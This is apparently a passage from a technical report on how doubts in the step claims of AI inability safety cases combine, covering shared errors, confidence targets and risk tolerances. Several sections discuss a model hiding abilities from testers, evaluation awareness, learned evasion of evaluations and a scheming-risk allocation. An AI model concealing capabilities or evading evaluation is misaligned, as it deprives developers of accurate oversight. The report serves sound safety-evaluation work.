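| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Sharing a small part of the doubt between claims barely changes the first column of results but greatly increases the last. If a tenth of the doubt is shared, the overall doubt falls by less than three percentage points, while the chance that three given claims are all false rises from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200.

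A real shared error need not make every claim false. Bad prompting might hide much of the model's ability at metalwork but little of its ability at arithmetic. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared error, and that each claim then has a 50% chance of being false. The error still accounts for 2.5 points of each claim's 5% doubt, but the overall doubt is now 27%, and the chance that two given claims are both false is 1.3% (own calculation). Compared with this milder version, the all-or-nothing model slightly understates the overall doubt and overstates the chance that several claims are all false.

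### Actors who lack one step and actors who lack several

Suppose the model supplies a step whenever the claim that it cannot is false. An actor who lacks only step 4 then has a 5% chance of getting help, whether or not the errors are correlated. Correlation changes the chance that at least one of ten such actors, each lacking a different step, gets help. If half the doubt is shared, that chance falls from 40% to 25%, so confidence in the overall claim falls more slowly as the number of steps grows.

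The cabinet-maker, who lacks three steps, needs three claims to be false at once. If half the doubt is shared, the chance of that rises from 0.0125% to 2.5%, or two hundredfold. People who lack several steps may also be far more numerous than people who lack one. Suppose that 100 people who lack one step and 10,000 who lack three make an attempt each year. The model would be expected to fill the gap for five of the one-step actors a year, whether or not the doubt is shared. For the three-step actors, the expected number is about one a year if the errors are independent and about 250 if half the doubt is shared (own calculation, with invented figures). The 250 averages two very different situations. There is a 97.5% chance of no shared error, in which case the model almost certainly equips none of the 10,000, and a 2.5% chance of one, in which case it equips them all.

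If the errors are correlated, a developer can fairly claim a lower probability that anything is wrong than if they were independent. The expected harm may still be higher, because people who need the model's help with only one step contribute as much to it as before, while everyone else contributes more.

Correlation also weakens DeepMind's argument that its model lacks at least one of stealth and situational awareness. If each claim has a 10% chance of being false, and half of that chance comes from an error they share, the chance that both are false rises from 1% to 5.3% (own calculation). A model with both abilities would be well placed to hide them from testers, so a shared error is a serious possibility.

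### Stating the absence of shared error as a claim

The common-cause model requires independent errors once the shared part is gone, and reviewers will often be unsure of that. They can avoid the assumption by adding a claim N to the safety case, which states that none of a list of shared errors is present. Let c now be the doubt in N, and let eᵢ be the doubt that remains in step claim i if N is true. The overall doubt divides into two cases:

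D = P(not-N) × P(some step claim false | not-N) + P(N) × P(some step claim false | N)

The probability after not-N can't exceed 1. By the sum rule, the probability given N can't exceed the sum of the remaining doubts. This gives

D ≤ c + (1 − c)(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

With the figures from the ten-step example, the limit is 27.5%. Adding up the original doubts of 5% would give 50%, because that counts the shared error ten times. The limit doesn't assume independence, yet it is less than three percentage points above the 24.8% from the common-cause model (own calculation).

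The limit improves only if the reviewer asks about each step, "If the prompting, the grader and the participants were all adequate, how much would you still doubt this claim?" The answer to "How much do you doubt the claim about step 4?" will be 5%, which already includes the shared error. If the answers stay at 5% out of habit, the limit comes to 51%, which is worse than before the reviewer separated the shared error.

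N also has to be specific enough to test. A developer might divide it into claims about elicitation, evaluation awareness, grading and participants, with doubts of 1%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.5%. By the sum rule, c is then at most 2.5%. Some errors affect only part of the process. If steps 5, 6 and 7 all rely on one workshop trial, the developer can make a separate claim that the trial is sound and count the doubt about it once instead of three times.

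Leaving a shared error off the list doesn't invalidate the limit on D, provided that reviewers still include it in their doubts about the individual steps. They will count it more than once, which makes the total too high. The omission is more dangerous in a calculation for actors who lack several steps. Anyone who multiplies the remaining doubts together, as if they were independent, will understate the chance that those claims are all false. Without independence, that chance is at most

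c + (1 − c) × (the smallest eᵢ among the missing steps)

In the example, this is 5% for any set of missing steps. If a shared error makes every claim false, the chance also can't fall below c, however well the developer tests the individual steps.

The rule for D also covers negative dependence, where the truth of one claim makes another more likely to be false. The common-cause model can't represent this, because its chance that two claims are both false is never lower than it would be with independent errors. The effect of negative dependence can be small. Suppose testers with a fixed budget have time to examine five of ten steps well, which leaves a doubt of 1% in each of those claims and 9% in each of the other five. A reviewer who doesn't know which steps were examined well should assign each claim a doubt of 5%. The overall doubt is 40.7%, only slightly above the 40.1% for independent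 errors (own calculation). Asking how the testers divided their time won't change the total in this example, but it will show which five claims need more work.

### Estimating the shared part

One way to estimate c is for a developer to retest models it once judged incapable, using better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and count how many conclusions change. Suppose there are twenty past cases with ten step claims each, and ten of the 200 conclusions reverse. The average doubt is 5% however the reversals are distributed. If they are spread over ten cases, the errors were probably separate. If all ten are in the same case, the original testers probably made one mistake that affected every claim in it.

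Such a record would be short. If c is 2.5%, there is a 60% chance that twenty cases contain no shared error. If twenty cases contain no joint reversal, we can say with 95% confidence that c is below 14%. Showing with the same confidence that c is below 2.5% would take 119 such cases (own calculation). Even these figures assume that the cases are independent, although one laboratory may have used similar methods in all of them. The new tests can also repeat an old mistake, for example if a model that recognised the first evaluation also recognises the second.

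Testers can also get some evidence from the current model by increasing the elicitation effort in stages and watching the scores. If most scores are still rising together at the last stage, the testers have not reached the model's limit, and c should be large. If the scores have levelled off, the doubt about elicitation can be smaller, unless the model is holding back. To check for that, a developer can train copies of the model to hide harmless abilities and see whether testers who don't know about these abilities find them. If the testers found all of 60 hidden abilities, their miss rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence (own calculation), but only for abilities hidden in the same way.

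An outside reviewer cannot do all of this alone. METR points out that traditional pre-release evaluations cannot rule out learned evasion, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The reviewer may only be able to estimate a range for c. If c is between 1% and 10% and the remaining doubts total 25%, the limit on the overall doubt is between 26% and 33% (own calculation). For actors who lack several steps, the same range could mean a tenfold difference in danger, since their chance of getting help is close to c.

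### Why a second team may help less than expected

A developer can also try to reduce c by asking another team to evaluate the same steps with different methods. Barrett and colleagues found that each component needed very high confidence, and they suggest that several diverse arguments for a single claim might ease that requirement. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of badly underestimating the model. By the same arithmetic as for two step claims, both teams get it wrong 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, but 2.6% of the time if half of the 5% comes from something that would mislead both. With that shared source of error, adding the second team roughly halves the doubt instead of cutting it to a twentieth.

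In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, two lines of evidence each give 49% confidence in a claim. Together they give 74% confidence if they are independent, but anything from 49% to 98% is possible if they are not. Bloomfield and Rushby advise trying out different assumptions about dependence and investigating further if the difference matters.

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system takes the majority answer, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each passed 200 random tests and was then run on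 a million more. Six never failed, and every program was correct more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the failures were independent.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is wrong when a computer works with limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had been used in an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing removes the unusual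 mistakes and leaves the common ones. If internal review of a safety case has the same effect, the errors it leaves are the ones an outside team is most likely to repeat.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson describe their experiment as a test of one hypothesis, statistical independence, and accuse some proponents of N-version programming of misrepresenting the experiment. They did not conclude that the technique is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption where software must almost never fail, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Inability arguments face the same difficulty when the doubt has to be very small, because there are too few past cases to test whether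 two evaluation teams fail independently.

Using different AI systems does not remove the problem either. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers could calculate a correlation for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

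Another 50 pairs had a correlation of zero or below, so some of the diversity was real. But this is weak evidence that programs avoid each other's mistakes, because when failures are so rare, two programs that never fail together will have a correlation just below zero even if they are unrelated.

Majority voting among three programs still helped. It cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, largely by removing isolated blunders. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three only 419 times. At the 95th percentile, voting barely reduced failures, from 429 to 419. Ron and colleagues also emphasise that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, but 10,296 of these (own calculation) were bound to succeed because they included at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed on their own. A second evaluation team should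 bring a similar benefit. It will probably catch the first team's isolated blunders but miss many of the mistakes that both teams would make.

Some of the recorded failures may be due more to the grader than to the programs. The specification did not make clear how to calculate certain angles. Two methods that agree in exact arithmetic gave different answers in borderline cases, and a program failed if its answer differed from the reference program's. A second team that used the first team's grader would inherit every such judgement.

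Knight and Leveson recommended a more deliberate approach than hoping for diversity, noting that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them. The equivalent for a safety case is to give the second team the list of shared errors in N and ask it to differ on each one, by using its own grader, recruiting participants from another occupation and eliciting the model's abilities in different ways. The reduction in c should then depend on how many of these changes the team made, not on the number of teams.

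### Revising the other claims after one fails

When an inspection finds a deficient component, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raise that component's failure probability and also adjust the probability that the same deficiency affects every redundant component in its group. The NRC reports that this second adjustment often contributes substantially to the seriousness of the finding.

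Step claims should be treated the same way. In the ten-step example with half the doubt shared, learning that claim 3 is false raises the doubt in each of the other nine from 5% to 51%, and the expected number of false claims among them from 0.45 to 4.6. If the errors were independent, neither figure would change, and the developer could repair claim 3 and leave the rest alone. With the milder shared error, which gives each claim a 50% chance of being false, the doubt in each of the others rises to 26% (own calculation).

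The developer should therefore find out why the claim failed before repairing it. If the cause was a misprint only in the instructions for task 3, doubts about the other nine steps can return to about their earlier level. If the testers used too few attempts or a poor prompt on every step, the developer has to repeat the other nine evaluations as well.

If a much more thorough evaluation confirms claim 3, that is also evidence for the other claims. The doubt in each of them falls from 5% to 2.6% in the all-or-nothing model, and to 3.9% with the milder error (own calculation). A developer who can run only one thorough evaluation should therefore choose a step where the suspected shared errors would be easy to see, so that the result is evidence about all ten claims.

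## Setting the confidence that each step claim must reach

A developer planning tests has to apply the rules for combining doubts in reverse, starting with the total risk that a decision-maker will accept and working out how much doubt to allow in each step claim. The decision-maker might set a limit, such as 5%, on the chance that at least one claim is false, which treats every false claim as equally bad. A limit on expected harm accounts for the consequences of each false claim, but someone has to estimate them.

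### From accepted harm to allowed doubt

Suppose that for each step there are some actors who lack only that step. Write dᵢ for the doubt in claim i, and Hᵢ for the harm per year that those actors would be expected to add if claim i were false. Then

Expected added harm = d₁H₁ + d₂H₂ + … + dₙHₙ

This sum is exact even if the errors depend on one another, because expected values add regardless of dependence. The only condition is that Hᵢ averages over all the ways claim i could be false, from a near miss to a large error.

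If a false claim adds 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of a serious event, and the tolerance is 1 in 100,000 a year, the doubts can add up to at most 1%. Split equally across ten steps, that allows 0.1% doubt per step, so the reviewer has to be 99.9% confident in every claim (own calculation, with invented figures).

That 1% is a limit on the sum of the doubts, which can be much larger than the chance that at least one claim is false. Suppose a shared error with a probability of 1% would make all ten claims false together. The error would help ten groups of actors at once and add about 1 in 100 a year to the risk, so the expected addition is 1 in 10,000, ten times the tolerance. Each claim has a doubt of 1%, so the doubts add up to 10% and exceed the limit, even though the chance that any claim is false is only 1% and would seem to meet it.

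Actors who lack several steps need a separate calculation, since the harm they add depends on the chance that several claims are false together. Suppose another group lacks steps 2, 5 and 6, and would add 1 in 100 a year if the model supplied all three. If the doubt in each claim is 0.1% and the errors are independent, this group adds almost nothing. If half of each doubt comes from an error that makes every claim false, the group adds about 5 in a million, or another half of the tolerance. A reviewer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to allow for a 0.1% chance that all three claims are false, the same as the doubt in any one of them. The group could then use up the whole tolerance by itself, so the target for each of the ten steps has to fall to 0.05% to keep the total within the tolerance (own calculation).

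Some of the tolerance may be used up even if every claim is true, because a step claim permits uplift up to its limit, and that uplift carries some risk. If that risk is 4 in a million a year, a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 leaves only 6 in a million for false claims, and the doubts can add up to at most about 0.6% instead of 1%.

The allowed doubt is also only as reliable as the estimate of Hᵢ. If the reviewer thinks a false claim is equally likely to add 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 a year, the expected harm depends on the average of the three, about 1 in 270, rather than the middle figure. The doubts can then add up to at most 0.27% (own calculation).

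### Where the tolerance could come from

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects limits that regulators in other industries use. The table shows some of them.

| Setting | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
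| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The British and Swiss limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. If a false step claim adds 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of such an accident, the doubts can add up to 0.1% under the British figure for acceptable risk. Under the Swiss figure, they can add up to only 1 in 100 million (own calculation), which no set of evaluations could support. A number copied from another industry is therefore of little use until somebody explains why that industry is the right comparison.

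According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators have nonetheless set their risk limits by copying other regulators. Others looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, and a few carried out a cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators took a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. Revenue would leave out many of those benefits, such as basic scientific advances.

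Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and the operator must keep reducing a risk between the limits until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer could convert both limits into allowed doubts. The UK nuclear limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. If a false claim would add 1 in 1,000 a year to the risk, doubts that add up to more than 10% would rule out release. Between 0.1% and 10%, the developer would have to keep testing until the cost of more tests was grossly disproportionate to their benefit (own calculation). These figures concern the death of one person, so a limit for a catastrophe should presumably be much lower.

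A tolerance also needs to specify the period and the scenarios it covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, longer than that period. They also say that a limit covering fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios make up a smaller part of the total risk. A company that releases four models a year, and allows each a risk of 1 in 100,000 for biological misuse and the same for cyberattacks, has accepted 8 in 100,000 in total (own calculation).

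Since the tolerance concerns added risk, the developer has to specify the baseline that the risk is added to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can treat its own contribution as small, and Koessler and colleagues fear that companies could then behave recklessly partly because they expect others to. They also want the increase stated in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

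### Numbers that AI safety work has used

Few developers have published a tolerance of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, established standards usually have explicit methods for deciding what risk is tolerable, but AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a developer must take further precautions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scored 22% for setting a risk tolerance. Its framework described the outcomes the developer wanted to prevent, and the reviewers advised adding a probability and a severity for each type of risk.

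Legislation sets a threshold for severity without giving a probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The paper uses the billion dollars as a rough reference for expected harm per year, but cautions that SB 53 applies the figure to a single incident. The difference is large, because tolerating a billion dollars a year in expected harm would permit, on average, one billion-dollar incident every year.

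The paper's cyber estimate, an example of the annual reading, is that public access to the most capable models of spring 2026 would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm. Attackers' access would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep that harm below $1 billion a year. Nearly three quarters of the $68 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, which individually cause far less harm than the statutory figure. The researchers also guessed most of the inputs and left out the benefits of AI for defence.

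For biological misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sketches a rule that would apply if the model multiplied an actor's chance of success by more than some ratio, perhaps two, in the upper tail of simulated estimates. It proposes no tolerance, and a ratio alone can't determine how much doubt to allow, because the added risk depends on the starting risk. Doubling a risk of one in a million adds one in a million, while doubling a risk of one in 1,000 adds one in 1,000.

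Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative limit instead of a number in their cyber template. They argue that tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that the field doesn't have. They call a qualitative limit the most intellectually honest choice, but admit that it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They leave the acceptable level to an outside body that has already weighed the benefits.

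The concern about false rigour is reasonable, because a calculated target can hide a guess about Hᵢ. But a board that prefers a qualitative verdict can still use the doubts in the claims to estimate the risk that the release adds. If ten claims each have a doubt of 5%, and a false claim adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the release adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year (own calculation). The board can then discuss whether that risk is acceptable, and vary the guess about Hᵢ to see how much it affects the result.

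Koessler and colleagues recommend a position between the two, in which companies define a risk tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, because estimates of capability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. In an inability argument, a company would use the tolerance to choose the limit in each step claim and the confidence that claim needs, but would not base the release decision on the final risk figure alone.

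They also worry that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they propose is to break the risk into events and have a different assessor estimate each one. This makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total, but an assessor who sees only one step can't easily notice an error that affects all of them, so someone still has to estimate the chance of such an error.

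### The claim of 1 in 40,000

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides a numerical tolerance between the branches of a safety case. In its example, a fictional company, RobotCorp, wants to use an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work alongside people. The safety case's main claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm from three months' use is below 1 in 10,000. Any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million counts as unacceptable.

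They split this limit equally between harms that involve human malice and harms that don't, which leaves 1 in 20,000 for each. They leave deliberate misuse to another safety case and split the allowance for harms without malice equally between scheming by the agent and honest mistakes. The resulting claim is that scheming causes unacceptable harm with a probability below 1 in 40,000. This figure is an allocation within an invented case, not a measurement of Gemini or a claim by its developer.

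Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues justify adding the allowances with a rule that assigns every harmful scenario to exactly one branch. A scenario with several causes goes to the branch of its main cause. They say they have not tested the rule on mixed scenarios, such as a person who exploits a scheming agent. They list the lack of a derivation for the original 1 in 10,000 figure as an open defeater, and say that the 1 in 40,000 figure also needs more justification.

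The allocation is also wrong one level down. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through RobotCorp's other systems, and the combined risk from both routes must stay within 1 in 40,000. The draft allocates all of that to the code and allows an unspecified "acceptable residual risk" for the other systems. If the risk from the code reached its full allowance, any risk from the other systems would push the total over the limit.

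The figure of 1 in 40,000 is the risk that the claim permits, though a reader could also mistake it for the doubt in the claim. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that the risk from scheming is below 1 in 40,000, and thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if that claim were false. The reviewer's overall risk is then up to about 1 in 8,000, which exceeds the limit for the entire case (own calculation, with invented figures). Dividing a risk limit among the branches doesn't establish how confident anyone must be in each branch. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had not yet assessed confidence, because the case was at too early a stage.

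### Equal targets and targets weighted by harm

Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). To simplify licensing, the regulators replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. Under a combined limit, an operator with hardly any toxic risk can accept more risk from debris.

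Doubt can be handled in the same way. Let D* be the largest doubt that the decision-maker allows in the overall claim. If every step gets the same target, the sum rule gives

d = D*/n

and if the errors are independent, the product rule gives

d = 1 − (1 − D*)^(1/n)

For ten steps and a D* of 5%, the target for doubt per step is 0.50% under the sum rule and 0.51% if the steps are independent. The 99.3% in the cyber fragment comes from the same calculation with seven components. Because the two targets are so close, a developer gains little by arguing for independence and can use the sum rule. Doubt about whether the list of steps is complete also counts toward the 5%. If a reviewer's doubt about completeness is 2%, only 3% remains for the ten steps, or 0.3% each (own calculation).

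Equal targets make sense if the decision-maker wants to limit the chance that any claim is false. Under a limit on expected harm, they can waste effort. Suppose there are two steps and a tolerance, T, of 1 in 100,000 a year. A false claim about step 2 would add 1 in 1,000 a year, because many people lack only that step. A false claim about step 5 would add only 1 in 100,000. If each step may use half of the tolerance,

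dᵢ = T/(nHᵢ)

and the targets are 0.5% for step 2 and 50% for step 5 (own calculation, with invented figures). The developer hardly needs to test step 5 at all.

A target of 50% looks absurd for a claim that the developer presents as true, and it would be better to drop the claim and count its whole contribution as added risk. In this example, however, that would use up the entire tolerance, so even the loose target reduces the counted risk. The target also doesn't account for people who lack both steps. For them, a 50% doubt about step 5 means that nearly all the protection comes from step 2. If there are many such people, the claim about step 5 needs a much stricter target than the formula gives.

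### The cheapest way to divide the doubt

Some claims cost far more to test than others. An arithmetic task might take an afternoon, and a workshop trial several months. Suppose that dividing the doubt in claim i by e (about 2.72) always costs the same amount, kᵢ. Reducing the doubt from aᵢ to dᵢ then costs kᵢ ln(aᵢ/dᵢ), and the total is

Cost = k₁ ln(a₁/d₁) + k₂ ln(a₂/d₂) + … + kₙ ln(aₙ/dₙ)

The developer wants the lowest cost at which the doubts add up to D*. Removing a little more doubt from claim i costs kᵢ/dᵢ for each unit removed. If this price is higher for one claim than for another, the developer can save money by relaxing the target for the expensive claim and tightening the other by the same amount. No saving remains once the price is equal for all the claims, so each doubt must be proportional to its kᵢ. Because the doubts add up to D*,

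dᵢ = D* × kᵢ/(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

In this report's own derivation, the formula does not depend on the starting doubts, unless it gives a claim more doubt than it had at the start. In that case, the developer can leave that claim alone and divide the rest of D* among the others.

Suppose nine of ten steps take one unit of effort each, the tenth takes eleven, and the total allowed doubt, D*, is 5%. The tenth step gets eleven twentieths of the allowed doubt, or 2.75%, and the others get 0.25% each. If every claim starts at a doubt of 50%, meeting these targets takes about 80 units, compared with 92 for equal targets (own calculation). This saves 14%, even though one step takes eleven times as much effort as each of the others, so a reviewer who prefers the simplicity of equal targets doesn't give up much.

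The formula gives the loosest target to the step that is hardest to test. This is uncomfortable, since hands-on work is expensive to test and may also be what the most dangerous actors lack. Weighting by harm can correct for it. If the limit is on expected harm, the same reasoning divides the tolerance instead of the doubt:

dᵢHᵢ = T × kᵢ/(k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

Suppose a false claim about a cheap step adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, a false claim about the expensive step adds 1 in 100, and the tolerance is 5 in 100,000. The target for each cheap step is again 0.25%, but the target for the expensive step falls to 0.275% because its greater harm almost cancels out its greater cost (own calculation, with invented figures).

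A developer who wants a loose target has a reason to exaggerate kᵢ, so a reviewer should ask for the actual costs of earlier evaluations. Treating kᵢ as constant is also an assumption. It fits sampling error well, because with a 1% limit, each further division of the doubt by e takes about 100 more clean trials. Reducing doubt about whether a test resembles the real step has no such fixed cost, and each further reduction may cost more than the last.

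### Subtracting the shared error

The targets so far leave nothing for errors that the evaluations share. Let c again be the doubt in claim N, which states that none of the listed shared errors is present, and let eᵢ be the doubt that remains in step claim i if N is true. The limit on the overall doubt was c + (1 − c)(e₁ + … + eₙ). Setting this equal to D* and giving every step the same target yields

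e = (D* − c) / (n(1 − c))

If D* is 5%, c is 3% and there are ten steps, each step can have about 0.2% doubt, compared with 0.5% if there were no shared error. The target for each step falls to 0.1% if c is 4%, and to 0.01% if c is 4.9%. If c is 5% or more, no target for the individual steps is strict enough to guarantee the total (own calculation).

The calculation assumes that a shared error always makes at least one claim false. This assumption can be only slightly pessimistic. If the error gives each of ten claims a 50% chance of being false, independently of the others, at least one will be false 99.9% of the time.

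Work on the shared error can therefore save more than it costs. Reducing c from 3% to 1% relaxes each step's target from 0.21% to 0.40%. Under the cost assumption above, this saves as much over the ten steps as it would cost to divide one step's doubt by e nearly seven times, and it requires dividing c by e only about once. The work is worthwhile unless dividing c by e costs more than about six times as much as dividing a single step's doubt by e (own calculation). More simply, the developer can treat N as an eleventh claim when dividing D*. If all eleven cost the same, N gets one eleventh of D*, so c should be about 0.45%.

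Shared error is even more damaging under a limit on expected harm. Suppose the tolerance is 5 in 100,000 a year and each false claim would add 1 in 1,000. The doubts may then add up to 5%. An error that makes all ten claims false would add about 1 in 100, so a chance c of 0.5% for such an error uses up the whole tolerance. The c of 3% that was allowed under a limit on the chance of any false claim would lead to six times the tolerance, even without counting people who lack several steps (own calculation).

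To estimate c, a developer first has to find out what the evaluations have in common, which the usual tree diagram of a safety case doesn't show. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, began with a real case in which somebody discovered, after the safety case had been issued, that a piece of test equipment was out of calibration, which put every result obtained with it in doubt. They propose labelling each item of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment they used, and the dates.

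Hobbs and colleagues tried this on a safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. A program flagged a 29-page report that one engineer had approved within three hours of its submission, then looked for her other approvals. She had approved almost all the verification reports, and casting doubt on her approvals reduced confidence in the main claim by 67.68%. That figure depends on the confidence values the program started with and how far it lowered them, so the exact percentage means little. The researchers treat such values as starting points to vary, not as accurate measurements. The method is better at ranking weak points than at measuring c. For step claims, the labels would include the prompt template, the grader, the group of participants and the version of the model. Any label that appears on most of the steps is a candidate for the list in N.

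### How many trials the targets require

Adding steps makes each step's target stricter, but the number of trials per step grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the target. The table shows how many clean trials are needed to show that the success rate on each step is below 1%, when the sampling doubts may total at most 5%. The doubt used here is the test's error probability, which is roughly right for a reviewer who began with even odds between a rate of zero and a rate of 1% (own calculation).

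| Number of steps | Sampling doubt allowed per step | Clean trials per step | Clean trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 1% | 459 | 2,295 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 | 5,280 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 597 | 11,940 |

A developer with ten steps needs 528 clean trials for each instead of 299, an increase of 77% for a target ten times as strict. Subtracting a shared error of 3% raises the number only to 616. The sum rule doesn't require independence, so the same 528 participants could attempt all ten steps, and the developer would need far fewer people than trials. But an unrepresentative group would then affect every claim, which increases the shared error c.

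Runs of this length without a success are hard to obtain even when every claim is true. Suppose the true success rate on each step is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. A run of 528 failures then happens 59% of the time, so a developer would pass on all ten steps only about once in 200 attempts. Planning for a few successes makes passing more likely but takes more trials. With about 1,260 trials per step and up to four successes allowed in each, the chance of passing on all ten steps rises to 91%, and the confidence in each claim stays at 99.5% (own calculation).

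More trials do not reduce the doubt that comes from the proxy gap, the user gap or later improvement of the model. A total doubt of 0.5% per step has to cover these too. If they contribute 0.4%, the sampling error may contribute only 0.1%, which takes 688 clean trials. If they contribute 0.5%, no number of trials is enough.

In the hobbyist example, each of the three step claims had a doubt of 10%, for a combined doubt of 27%. To meet a target of 0.5%, the combined doubt has to fall to less than a fiftieth of that, and this leaves none of the target for uncertainty from sampling. If the steps share part of the doubt, the developer can count that part once, in c, but c then has to be small.

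Such a small doubt would also be hard to justify. If the developer relies on past comparisons between proxies and realistic tests, it would need 598 independent comparisons, none with a misleading proxy, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of proxies are misleading (own calculation).

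## Working through a complete case and reviewing it

Suppose a developer claims that a model does not help anyone complete a harmful process with eight steps. For each step, the developer claims that no listed type of user succeeds more than 1% of the time with the model's help. The decision-maker accepts a 5% chance that at least one of the eight claims is false. The case is invented, and every figure derived from it is this report's own calculation. DeepMind's published scheming case could not supply the inputs because it does not analyse how much confidence its claims need, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out.

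The developer used the same prompt template, grader and pool of participants for all eight tests. It puts the chance of a shared error, c, at 1%, made up of 0.4% for weak elicitation and 0.2% each for evaluation awareness, grading and participants. A shared error would make all eight claims false. The developer also estimates the doubt, e, that would remain in each claim if there were no shared error. The full doubt in a claim includes the chance of a shared error, so for claim 7, where e is 2%, it is 1% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.98%.

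| Steps | Remaining doubt in each claim, e | Full doubt in each claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 and 6 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 7 and 8 | 2% | 3.0% |

### Five totals from the same inputs

The developer could report any of five totals, depending on how it treats dependence. The last column shows these totals after further tests have cut the doubt in claims 5 to 8 to 0.5% each.

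| Treatment | Overall doubt at first | After further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single doubt | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Common-cause model | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Shared error counted once, then the sum rule | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Independence (product rule on the full doubts) | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Plain sum of the full doubts | 15.1% | 11.2% |

A developer who reported the largest single doubt, 3.0%, as the total could say that the case met the 5% limit before the further tests. That total is correct only if claim 7 is false whenever any other claim is false, and the developer has no evidence for that.

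The common-cause model assumes that the remaining errors are independent, and gives

1 − 0.99 × (0.998 × 0.996 × 0.99 × 0.98)² = 7.9%

Adding up the remaining doubts instead gives 7.2%, and the limit on the overall doubt is 1% + 0.99 × 7.2%, or 8.1%. Adding requires no assumption about the remaining errors and raises the limit by only 0.2 points, so a reviewer should prefer it, though the case fails on either figure.

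Claims 5 to 8 contribute 6 of the 7.2 points, so the developer tests them further. The remaining doubts then add up to 3.2%, the limit on the overall doubt falls to 4.2%, and the case passes. The plain sum is still 11.2%, more than twice what the decision-maker accepts.

### Two ways for the 1% to be wrong

The two figures are seven points apart because the plain sum counts the 1% shared error eight times instead of once. The case therefore passes only if the developer can justify the 1%, which a reviewer could dispute in two ways.

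The reviewer might accept the full doubt in each claim but think that only half a point of it is shared. The other half then belongs to the claims separately and counts eight times. With the full doubts held fixed, the limit is

D ≤ (sum of the full doubts) − 7c

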